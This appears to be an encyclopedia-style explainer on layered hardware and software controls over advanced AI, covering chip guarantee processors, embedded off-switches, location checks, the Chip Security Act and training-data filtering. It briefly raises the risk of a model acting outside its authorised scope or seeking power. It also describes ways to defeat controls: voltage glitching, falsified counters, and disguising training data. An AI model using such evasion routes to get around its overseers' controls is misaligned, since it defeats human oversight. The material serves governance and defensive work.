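# Layered hardware and software controls over advanced AI systems

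## What are layered hardware and software controls?

Layered hardware and software controls are a proposed way of keeping advanced AI systems within agreed limits. The hardware controls are built into tamper-resistant parts of the chips and data centres that run AI. The software controls include, for example, a filter that checks a chatbot's answer before the user sees it. Engineers can rewrite the software controls as models and threats change. All the controls around one AI system make up its safeguard stack, and each control is a layer.

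Software controls are more developed than hardware controls. AI companies routinely run software safeguards on their commercial models. AI chips already include some security features, but the full hardware layer that researchers envision is still mostly a proposal, with little built beyond early prototypes.

### From the chip to the user

A chatbot runs on a stack of machinery in a data centre. The bottom layer is the AI accelerator, a chip such as a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit) that does the calculations for training and running AI models. Its memory holds the model weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that contain what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough accelerators can run the model.

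The first layer above the bare chip is firmware, the low-level code that starts the device and manages its parts. The next is a host computer with its own processor and operating system, which loads the weights and sends work to the accelerator. The model runs on top of these layers and produces the answer a fragment at a time. The top layer is serving software, which takes in the user's text and sends the answer back.

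*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares four ways of adding controls to an accelerator: building new parts into the chip or its circuit board, attaching parts to finished boards, changing the firmware, and changing the software on the host. Parts inside the chip give the best security but take the longest to become available. Firmware and software changes are quickest, but they depend on the limited security the device already has. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) has a broader scope, covering data, computing hardware, models and deployment. It lists tamper protection for chips alongside preventing model theft and detecting dangerous requests as they reach a running model.

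| Place in the stack | Example of a control | State |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator and its housing | Guarantee processor (a proposed auxiliary processor that watches the accelerator and enforces agreed rules on it) inside a protective enclosure | Designed |
| Firmware | Check that the manufacturer signed the code | Deployed |
| Firmware | Licence that a regulator or manufacturer must renew for the chip to keep working | Designed |
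| Host computer | Monitoring program in an isolated region of the processor | Isolated regions deployed; this use in development in 2025 |
| Model | Training to refuse harmful requests | Deployed |
| Serving software | Filters on questions and answers | Deployed |

A control's position matters because each layer relies on the ones beneath it. An attacker who controls the operating system can skip a filter that runs on it. *Roots of Trust*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, explains more generally that many protections are implemented in software and that a vulnerability in any component below them can compromise them.

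### Roots of trust, attestation and tampering

The root of trust is a small component that engineers assume works correctly, and every other check relies on it. NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* includes hardware, firmware and software, but in a safeguard stack the root of trust is hardware. Typically, it checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware when the device powers up and lets only signed code run, a procedure known as Secure Boot. Rollback protection also checks the version number, so that an owner cannot reinstall old firmware with a known vulnerability.

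Attestation, a signed statement by hardware about which hardware and software are running, extends this assurance to a remote inspector. The device computes a short fingerprint of the code it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that should never leave the chip. The inspector checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved code. However, anyone who extracts the secret key can sign false statements, and even a true statement identifies the program without showing that it does its job well.

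A trusted execution environment is a processor region that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Cloud companies use them to run customers' software without being able to read their data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how an auditor could use one to test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. Some of the necessary hardware already exists. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, Nvidia had already built trusted execution environments into its H100 accelerator, and its latest data-centre chips verified their firmware. CNAS adds that these protections do not hold against someone with physical access to the chip.

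An attacker with physical access to a chip can attempt attacks that a remote hacker cannot. In one that Petrie and Aarne describe, the attacker disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment when Secure Boot checks a signature. On a device without protection against this, the check can wrongly pass, and the device then runs the attacker's firmware.

O'Gara and colleagues call a measure "tamper-resistant" if it raises the cost of interference beyond the budgets of some attackers but not all. A tamper-evident measure leaves a trace that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply, but it does not stop the interference. A tamper-respondent device reacts to an intrusion, for instance by deleting its keys. "Tamper-proof" would mean that no relevant attacker could succeed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls its proposed enclosure tamper-proof, but the term is better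 read as an aim than as a property that anyone has demonstrated.

The kind of tamper protection a rule needs depends on what the owner has promised. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough to check what a company has already done with its chips, provided that nobody can tamper with many devices unnoticed. A promise about future use is harder to secure, because an owner who no longer minds getting caught can break the seal and keep using the accelerator. The enclosure therefore has to disable the accelerator permanently before the owner can get past the rules.

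### Where defence in depth comes from

Using several layers so that safety can survive the failure of one is an old idea, and engineers call it defence in depth. It entered nuclear safety in the 1960s and early 1970s, by the account of three engineers at the French utility EDF, Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017), in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*. The standard statement is IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It traces the idea back to physical barriers between radioactive material and the environment. Barriers alone proved insufficient, because the barriers themselves needed protecting, and the scheme grew to five levels:

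1. Prevent abnormal operation, through cautious design and good construction.
2. Detect and control abnormal operation when it occurs.
3. Control the accidents that the designers planned for, with dedicated safety systems.
4. Manage severe accidents and limit their progress.
5. Protect people outside the plant through emergency response.

Much of this scheme is designed for situations where something has already gone wrong, but prevention still has priority because a plant's behaviour becomes harder to predict once it leaves normal conditions. The advisory group also treats the independence of the levels as a key element, since a flood or fire can start an accident and also disable the equipment for coping with it. For some events, such as the sudden rupture of a reactor vessel, independent levels are not feasible, so designers rely on better materials, inspection and wider safety margins.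 The group also warns that having several levels does not justify running the plant with one missing. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) applies the principle to small modular reactors.

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) gave the best-known picture of layered defence, comparing the layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are unsafe acts by people on the spot, such as the Chernobyl operators' switching off one safety system after another. Others come from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers introduce and that can lie dormant for years.

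The Swiss cheese metaphor fits accidents better than attacks. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, an article on the metaphor's limits, notes that it emphasizes randomness rather than deliberate action. An attacker looks for holes instead of waiting for them to line up by chance, and an adaptive adversary also studies the safeguards and changes his method to suit them. At a nuclear site, for example, a fence only delays an intruder unless guards respond. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* explains that the barriers at such sites are not independent, because they serve to detect or delay an intruder and both functions need a response.

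*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) uses cybersecurity as its main model for managing the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, partly because cybersecurity has faced active opponents from the start. Its opening example is a January 1961 accident in which a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. Ee and colleagues conclude that even a handful of layers may be too few, and the case also shows that one event can disable several layers at once.

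Three principles for layering controls come from nuclear safety. Layers should be independent, so that a single cause cannot defeat several of them. The Fukushima disaster is an example of lost independence, because the tsunami disabled external power lines, emergency generators and several backup batteries together. Layers should also be diverse in design, in case one type has an undiscovered fault, and redundant, with backups.

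Ee and colleagues caution that the analogy with reactors has limits. Reactors follow a fairly small number of well-understood designs and have a safe state, shutdown, to return to. AI systems vary far more in their design and in how they can fail. Most importantly, AI systems are software, and software failures are systematic, meaning they arise from the system as a whole rather than from one worn-out part. Ee and colleagues take this point from the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf.

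The usual calculation that a second layer multiplies safety assumes that layers fail independently. If a pump breaks because a bearing wears out, a second pump will probably still be running, and engineers can estimate how often such failures happen. A flaw in a program is present in every copy, and an input that triggers it in one copy will usually trigger it in the next, so a duplicate adds almost no protection. An error in a chip's design is just as systematic, because every chip of that design shares it. This makes the contrast Ee and colleagues draw between predictable hardware and unpredictable software less convincing.

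Their recommendations concern the companies that build frontier models. They leave for future work what others, including firms in the semiconductor supply chain, should contribute. Proposals to combine hardware and software controls address part of that question.

### Four sources of danger

Whether a layer is useful depends on who or what it has to stop. Most of the discussion concerns four cases, which differ in how much of the stack the threat can reach.

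A user seeking harmful help, say with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, can interact with an AI system only through its text box, but that is often enough to cause trouble. Ee and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users pushed into producing highly offensive output within 24 hours of its launch in 2016.

An outside hacker or an employee may try to steal a copy of a model's weights. Once that copy runs on other machines, the developer's filters no longer restrict its use.

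A chip owner may also break an agreed rule, such as a limit on the size of training runs or a ban on moving chips to another country. CNAS cites a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has usually protected the user from attackers, but here the user may be the attacker, with physical access to the device and plenty of time.

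The last source of danger is a model that acts outside its authorised scope in pursuit of a task or goal. O'Gara and colleagues count loss of control among the longer-term risks, which could happen if people hand over decisions to AI systems under competitive pressure or accidentally build agents that seek power. The model is already running on the machines meant to contain it, so no outsider has to break in.

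Refusal training and an output filter are redundant layers because either could stop the same harmful request alone. Neither helps against chip smuggling. A check on a chip's location might, but it wouldn't help against a paying customer who asks a dangerous question. Layers that stop different threats are complementary, and neither can replace the other. The number of layers alone is therefore a poor measure of protection, because a stack of ten may include only one, or none, that works against a particular danger.

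### Graceful failure

Every layer will fail at some point, so what happens afterwards also matters. A failure is graceful if the harm is limited, someone notices the fault, and there is time to respond and recover. Four measures make it possible to compare how gracefully different systems fail.

The first is how much harm gets through before anyone stops it, since a filter that fails may let through one harmful answer or a thousand. The second is time to detection. A failure may be detected within seconds or never. Cybersecurity guidance treats the two together. Ee and colleagues describe "damage-limiting operations", a term from a NIST standard, which aim both to detect an intruder's success and to restrict its effects.

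Room to respond is the time between detection and the point where damage becomes unavoidable, along with the means to act in that time. Nuclear engineers learned its value from studies of severe accidents. The IAEA's advisory group found that in most cases a substantial period passes between the first fault and the point when core damage can no longer be prevented, and that a prepared crew can use this period. An alarm that sounds after that point provides no room to respond, however fast it was.

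How well layered controls work also depends on what happens when a layer breaks. A layer that fails closed blocks operation, and one that fails open lets operation continue unchecked. Failing closed prevents unchecked operation, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms could disrupt training across thousands of chips. If each chip raised one false tamper alarm every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day. Few operators would accept a system in which each alarm permanently disabled a chip.

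Recovery, the fourth measure, is the return to a safe working state, and it varies most with the source of the danger. If a customer misuses the system, the developer can patch a filter and close the account. Stolen weights are much worse, since the developer can fix the security flaw but cannot retrieve the copies.

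## What can hardware enforce on an AI chip?

Anyone who steals a model's weights still needs accelerators to run them, which is a large part of the case for putting controls in the chip. These controls stay with the accelerator even if someone resells it or replaces all its software. But a chip has access only to arithmetic, memory contents, network traffic and power draw, so it can count operations fairly directly but cannot directly detect their purpose.

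Most of the designs below that could block forbidden AI work are still proposals. The tools that companies have deployed report on chips, and people must act on those reports.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed box

One of the most detailed proposals is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie and Aarne developed for ARIA, a British research funding agency. It adds a guarantee processor to an accelerator to enforce rules that authorised parties can update, and a secure enclosure to protect both chips from tampering. A developer could then prove a claim such as "no training run here used more than 10²⁶ operations" without showing anyone its code, data or weights, because the guarantee processor would check the claim locally and sign a certificate with the result.

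The guarantee processor could monitor the accelerator's memory, incoming instructions, network traffic, built-in performance counters and power use. Using several of these measurements makes cheating harder because the owner has to falsify all of them consistently. Power readings are difficult to fake without altering the hardware. A flexHEG prototype that existed by April 2025 relied on power readings taken from outside the accelerator.

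Using these measurements to decide whether a rule was broken is harder. The simplest method is to store logs and memory snapshots for human auditors, but that exposes a lot of the developer's work. A program could instead classify workloads by their typical patterns. Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner who doesn't mind getting caught could keep adjusting a forbidden job until the classifier passed it.

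They therefore recommend an ambitious research project to develop a system in which the developer declares every operation as the accelerator performs it. The guarantee processor would recompute a random sample of these operations and compare the answers. Ideally, it would be powerful enough to double-check one of the 192 main computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. In 2025, they expected this approach to need significant research before anyone could deploy it.

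Given an accurate record of operations, it is relatively easy to check some rules, such as those about how many accelerators worked together or how many operations went into an output. Petrie and Aarne hope that later versions could check whether a developer is using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or ran its safety evaluations properly. These checks establish facts about a computation, but not whether a particular answer is harmful.

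In one design for the secure enclosure, a fine conductive mesh runs through the walls, sensors monitor its electrical properties, and a battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. If someone cuts the mesh, the device can erase its keys or destroy the accelerator, for instance by discharging a capacitor into it.

Manufacturers have protected small cryptographic devices in this way for decades. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products on sale held the highest rating under FIPS-140, the US government standard for such devices. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although someone had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think a nation-state could probably get past the best current enclosures, and they could not estimate what each additional device would cost the attacker.

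An AI accelerator is also much harder to seal than a small cryptographic device. A Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to let out, and any opening for air or liquid is a possible way in for an attacker. An enclosure for a whole rack is probably quicker to design than one for each chip, but racks need repairs, and a single breach would expose many accelerators.

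Both sides of an agreement have to be able to trust the guarantee processor, since a hidden backdoor could let one side spy on the other's chips or disable them. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the processor's design and checking randomly chosen chips against it. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and use the output that at least two of them produce.

### The interlock and encrypted clusters

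An owner could feed false readings to a guarantee processor that plugs in beside the accelerator. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock, a component on the accelerator's data path. In the full design, all data and instructions entering the accelerator pass through the interlock, which can record or block them. This design also lets engineers treat the accelerator as a black box, which helps because manufacturers keep most of its internal design secret.

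How much the interlock covers depends on where it sits. For existing machines, Petrie and Aarne favour the network interface controller, which connects accelerators to the wider data-centre network and which some companies already replace with their own version. However, this controller handles only the slowest part of the traffic. An H100 exchanges data with its memory at about 3,000 gigabytes per second and with neighbouring accelerators at up to 900, but its route to the wider network carries only 128. An interlock there could follow a job that spans many servers, but to check work inside one server it would also have to read the accelerator's memory.

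Large training runs use many thousands of accelerators, and each one on its own may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. The guarantee processors therefore need to establish which accelerators are working together. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, called encrypted cluster formation, accelerators cannot exchange usable data until their guarantee processors have shared keys:

1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which others.
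2. Each guarantee processor reads this plan and lists the devices it will send to.
3. It looks up their public keys, either in a table on the device or through an outside governance service that also has to approve the connection.
4. It generates a random session key to encrypt its outgoing data and sends that key, itself encrypted, to the approved recipients.
5. The recipients decrypt the session key and use it to read the incoming data. They can also check the approval again first.

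Encrypting the traffic between accelerators would make a limit on cluster size enforceable, because an accelerator outside the approved group could not read the data it needs to take part. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encryption would take about 0.5% of an H100's computing power for traffic to the wider network, 3% for the links between neighbouring accelerators, and 11% for all memory traffic. Dedicated circuits might reduce this overhead.

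For efficiency, the protocol has each device use one session key for all its recipients. An attacker who breaks into one device therefore obtains the keys of every device that sends to it, and could then read those devices' transmissions or impersonate them.

### Counting operations across a cluster

Regulators already use the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) in a training run as a rough proxy for a model's capabilities. The EU AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that such rules rely on figures that companies report themselves. A company could claim that most of its data centre is serving customers when the whole facility is training one model. It could also present one long training run as several unrelated short ones.

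Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG design attaches a computing history to the data. At the start, the operator switches each accelerator off and on to clear its memory, and the accelerator's interlock opens a log with a new session name and a count of zero. The count rises as the accelerator works. Whenever the accelerator sends data, its interlock first sends its whole log. The receiving interlock adds any new sources to its own log and keeps the higher of the two counts for sources already listed.

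The log keeps a separate count for each source because a single total would count some work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single total, B's result arrives marked 3,000, and A adds this to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. With separate counts, A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

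A log for a million sources takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators commonly exchange. An accelerator that sends data as a continuous stream could do more work on the data after the log has gone out. The interlock therefore adds an allowance for extra operations to the log in advance and halts the stream if the accelerator exceeds it.

Data from outside the cluster is harder to handle, because an owner could take a half-trained model out and bring it back disguised as training data with no history. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors inspect incoming data and register its digital fingerprint. Alternatively, the interlock could accept only data whose fingerprint was recorded a set time earlier, perhaps three months. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a cap of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay at each restart, reaching 10²⁷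 would take at least 30 months. This would slow a cheating owner considerably but not stop them. Users' questions are also outside data, so the system would have to let small amounts through without delay and track the total.

The scheme also depends on each interlock having an accurate count of its own accelerator's work. An owner with physical access might try to falsify that count by opening the enclosure or by separating an added guarantee processor from the accelerator it monitors. Even a perfect count becomes less useful as algorithms improve, because developers can then reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ansari lists such improvements among the main threats to rules based on computing power.

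### Thousands of small off-switches

FlexHEG concentrates its security in one processor and one enclosure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading security over thousands of small "security blocks" inside the accelerator's own circuits. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as a piece of addition logic or a switch that routes data.

A block of circuitry on the chip holds a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on and must be refilled before the chip can do any authorised operations. Each operation then reduces it by one. To refill it, the block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever grants permission, such as a regulator. The regulator signs a licence valid only for that number, so the owner cannot reuse an old one. The block then checks the signature against a public key wired into its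 circuits. When the allowance runs out, the block stops the function it controls, so the chip turns itself off unless it keeps receiving permission. This matters if a chip is stolen, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded location.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would therefore take at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

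Petrie argues that his design reverses the usual advantage of attackers, who normally need to succeed only once while defenders must stop every attack. Disabling one block achieves almost nothing, because the others still stop the chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits packed around them. Petrie's main goal is to prevent a secret project with a billion-dollar budget from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Resisting a state that openly attacks the chips is a more ambitious goal.

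An owner with physical access could try to disturb the chip's voltage during a licence check, edit its circuits with specialised tools, or find a route through the chip that no block controls. Adding more blocks makes the first two attacks harder. It does not help if someone steals the keys that sign licences, or if the block has a design flaw, because all 10,000 copies would share it. Petrie therefore recommends putting several different block designs on each chip. One of them reveals small parts of a long secret that the chip shares with the licensing authority, and uses no cryptography.

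Ansari's main criticism is that the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single protective boundary around them. But Petrie includes secure enclosures among his additional defences, so a manufacturer could combine the two approaches.

An off-switch can disable a chip, but it cannot distinguish one use from another. It counts operations and checks for a licence, so a licensed chip can train or run anything. An authority that wants to set conditions on use needs other evidence of what the owner is doing, and can refuse the next licence if that evidence shows a violation. Off-switches are therefore much better suited to disabling stolen and smuggled chips than to preventing misuse by an approved owner.

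### Existing counters and partial limits

H100s already contain performance counters for FLOPs, instructions, memory accesses, power and link traffic, according to an analysis by the think tank RAND that Ansari cites. With some added logic, the chip could enforce a maximum set by a licence. This would be the cheapest way to meter a chip, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a hostile owner. The counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware, so an owner who gained control of the firmware might be able to falsify their readings.

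Ansari suggests using these counters in the near term for domestic regulation, where cloud companies are cooperative, and using enclosed guarantee processors where higher stakes require more assurance.

Hardware could also slow a chip down instead of stopping it. Petrie and Aarne discuss this as a safeguard for owners, who might fear that whoever controls the updates will impose crippling rules. The chip could have a slower fallback mode that no update can remove. The right speed for this mode is hard to choose, because owners could ignore new rules while losing little performance if it is too fast, and the fallback would be useless to them if it is too slow. Nobody could patch a security flaw in the fallback without the owners' cooperation, either.

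### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari assessed 20 hardware-level mechanisms in April 2026 and rated them on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that a functional prototype or a production system exists, and "near-term" means that the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is technically plausible but has no working prototype, while a "speculative" one is only a concept. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. The ratings for monitoring show how much readiness depends on the task:

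| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Currently deployable | Do not cover companies' own data centres |
| Software that recognises AI training from usage patterns | Currently deployable with cooperative users; near-term against evasion | 95% accurate in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against evasion |
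| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can split their work between providers |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI | Cannot alone distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | No functional prototype |

According to Ansari, the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least mature. They include on-chip counting, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement built into the hardware. Most monitoring that is possible now takes place outside the chip and works best when the company cooperates.

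Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to fully develop on-chip mechanisms. Deploying them widely enough would take another 4 years, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Petrie and Aarne's estimate for flexHEG is similar, at 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts active work. They allow 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to all leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier development. Onni Aarne contributed to both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups would be.

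Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. They thought a version added to existing accelerators might take two to four years if integration went smoothly. The 2027 target looks unachievable because on-chip metering still required basic development in April 2026.

Much of the delay comes from chips that companies have already sold. Nobody can add circuits to a finished chip, so older accelerators stay outside the system until they wear out or become obsolete for frontier development. Obsolete chips could still run a stolen model or train a smaller one. If production of new chips grows more slowly than it has, the older ones will remain important for longer.

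An operator could add controls to machines already in a data centre, for example by installing a new network controller or sealing a rack of accelerators. But an added part is easier to disconnect than one built into the chip, and installing it requires the owner's cooperation, which a smuggler has no reason to give.

Ansari adds that hardware controls are practical largely because only a few companies can make advanced chips, and that this concentration may last only about as long as the controls take to develop.

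### The case for tamper evidence

Ansari argues that hardware controls should aim for tamper evidence, as the IAEA's nuclear inspections do, rather than try to prevent all tampering. Companies, well-funded criminal groups and states have very different resources, and no known enclosure is certain to keep out a state. A more realistic goal is to ensure that nobody can tamper with many chips unnoticed.

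Tamper-evident hardware is probably also simpler to build, because it needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne think inspectors could fairly easily adapt the seals and continuous video surveillance they use for nuclear material, especially as data centres typically have cameras already. They estimate this would take 2 to 10 person-years. False alarms also do less harm, since they lead to an inspection rather than a ruined accelerator.

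Tamper-evident seals can fail, and some Cold War designs have apparently been broken. But secretly forging thousands of seals in a working data centre is much harder than forging one. A bigger problem is that the evidence is useful only if an inspector can reach it and someone will act on it. Tamper evidence therefore suits domestic regulation and treaties that all parties still want to keep. Dealing with smuggled chips or openly broken agreements requires hardware that disables itself, which is much further from being ready.

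### Checking where chips are

A more immediate problem is that governments often do not know where advanced chips end up. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who studied location tracking with two colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He cautions that such estimates are very uncertain because investigators know only about the smuggling they have detected.

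CSET considers ping-based location verification the most viable way to track chips. A trusted server in a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away by fibre. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply. Because the owner can't make the signal travel faster, making a distant chip seem close would require extracting its key and using it on a machine near the server.

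Location verification can work on some chips already in use, because modern accelerators have the necessary attestation keys. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a successful demonstration on H100s. IAPS, a Washington think tank, found in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only version seemed feasible and relatively cheap. CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would usually be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China.

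CSET's researchers compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. In their simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. Feldgoise says the ping method still has serious limitations and recommends physical inspections as a supplement.

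A location check does not stop a chip from working. A chip that fails to reply may be in China, or it may be in Malaysia with a faulty connection, so someone has to investigate. CSET expects the checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but considers it impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter. The checks also do not show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent accelerators in another country without importing any, and the US Commerce Department introduced separate rules on this remote access in November 2026.

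### The Chip Security Act

Location checks may soon become a legal requirement in the United States. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make companies secure the advanced chips they export. The bill's original text does not require new hardware, since it defines a "chip security mechanism" to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

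The bill passed its first major vote on 26 March 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by 42 votes to 0 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*).

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who notes a lack of legal experience, examines the committee's version of the Act. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the Act became law to require security mechanisms on exported chips and to issue a rule on reporting suspected diversion and tampering. Stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory for about four years, because the department would have two years to assess them and two more to require them.

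Rehman also criticises the provision for "periodic" inspections, which an owner could prepare for by moving incriminating equipment elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at random or at very short notice for this reason.

Supporters then tried to include the Act in the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. By 11 November the Act was in the Senate's version, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to put the Act in the final package. Her unnamed sources said that the text had changed little and that congressional leaders would publish it soon. Congress had not yet passed the package, so the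 Act was not yet law.

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had described chip tracking as untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, however, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power.

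Fleet Intelligence, a program that customers install on their own servers, collects data on the health and inventory of their chips. Nvidia's tracking software uses network delays to estimate location, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. It also uses attestation on the two newest generations of chips to confirm that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, but it did not give a date for the new requirement or explain how it would verify locations during audits.

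Eastland says companies could comply with the Act through either location tracking or inventory monitoring. CSET found that inventory tools were not secure enough. A smuggler can leave the software off a diverted chip, and the only sign would be a chip missing from the records. The Commerce Department can notice this only if it knows which chips should be in the records, but the version of the Act that Rehman examined makes it optional to record every exported chip's location and user.

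## What can software safeguards judge that hardware cannot?

Activity on a chip is almost identical whether a model is answering a question about weakening a virus for a vaccine or one about making the same virus more dangerous, because the model runs both through the same weights. Checking the program's signature doesn't distinguish the questions either, because the same approved program answers both.

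Telling the two apart requires a program trained on language to interpret the words. Engineers could run such a program on a guarantee processor, but it would still be software, with the same kinds of mistakes and the same need for updates. Software that runs beside the model can also use context that a chip's readings don't include, such as the user's earlier conversations. If the model is an agent, one that acts through tools such as a command line, the software can compare the model's actions with its assigned task.

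Even when software safeguards can read a user's words, the user's purpose is often a guess, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can send the same question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's most capable broadly released model at the time, describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent, although the whole conversation can.

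Developers can place safeguards at several points between the training data and the outside network:

| Layer | Input | Decision | Speed of revision | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filter | Documents | Keep or remove | Slow: needs a new model | Removes harmless science |
| Refusal training | The conversation | Help or refuse | Moderate: needs more training and testing | Gives in to a disguised request, or refuses a harmless one |
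| Input and output classifiers | Questions and answers | Allow or block | Fast: a separate program | Stop legitimate work, or miss an unfamiliar trick |
| Activation probes | Numbers inside the model | Flag for review | Fast, but a new model needs new probes | Raise many false alarms |
| Rules on actions | An agent's commands and tool requests | Allow or deny | Very fast: a change of settings | Permit a harmful use of an allowed action |
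| Network isolation | Attempts to connect | Connect or refuse | Fast for one setting, weeks for a redesign | Leaves a forgotten route open |

### Safeguards inside the model

The earliest safeguard acts before the model exists. Developers remove documents on a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They built a filter with two stages:

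1. A keyword search looks for terms from a list that a language model drew up from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in, which was true of about 92% of the main training data.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, reads the remaining documents and separates the dangerous material from ordinary biology.

The second stage, a classifier, reduces the number of harmless documents removed. In the final phase of training, the keyword search alone would have removed 9.36% of documents, and adding the classifier cut this to 4.96%. For the main training data, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed everything the search caught, because they preferred losing harmless documents to keeping dangerous ones. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing operations that training needed.

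The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed material, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. But these were small research models with 6.9 billion parameters, and the questions tested harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user or a search tool supplies. Filtering probably works best where the danger depends on specialised facts, whereas the ability to find security flaws grows largely out of general programming skill, which developers want to keep.

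In refusal training, developers take a model that already has the knowledge and train it further to decline harmful requests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around earlier refusals. The model itself then decides how to respond based on the conversation, and can help with one part of a request while declining another.

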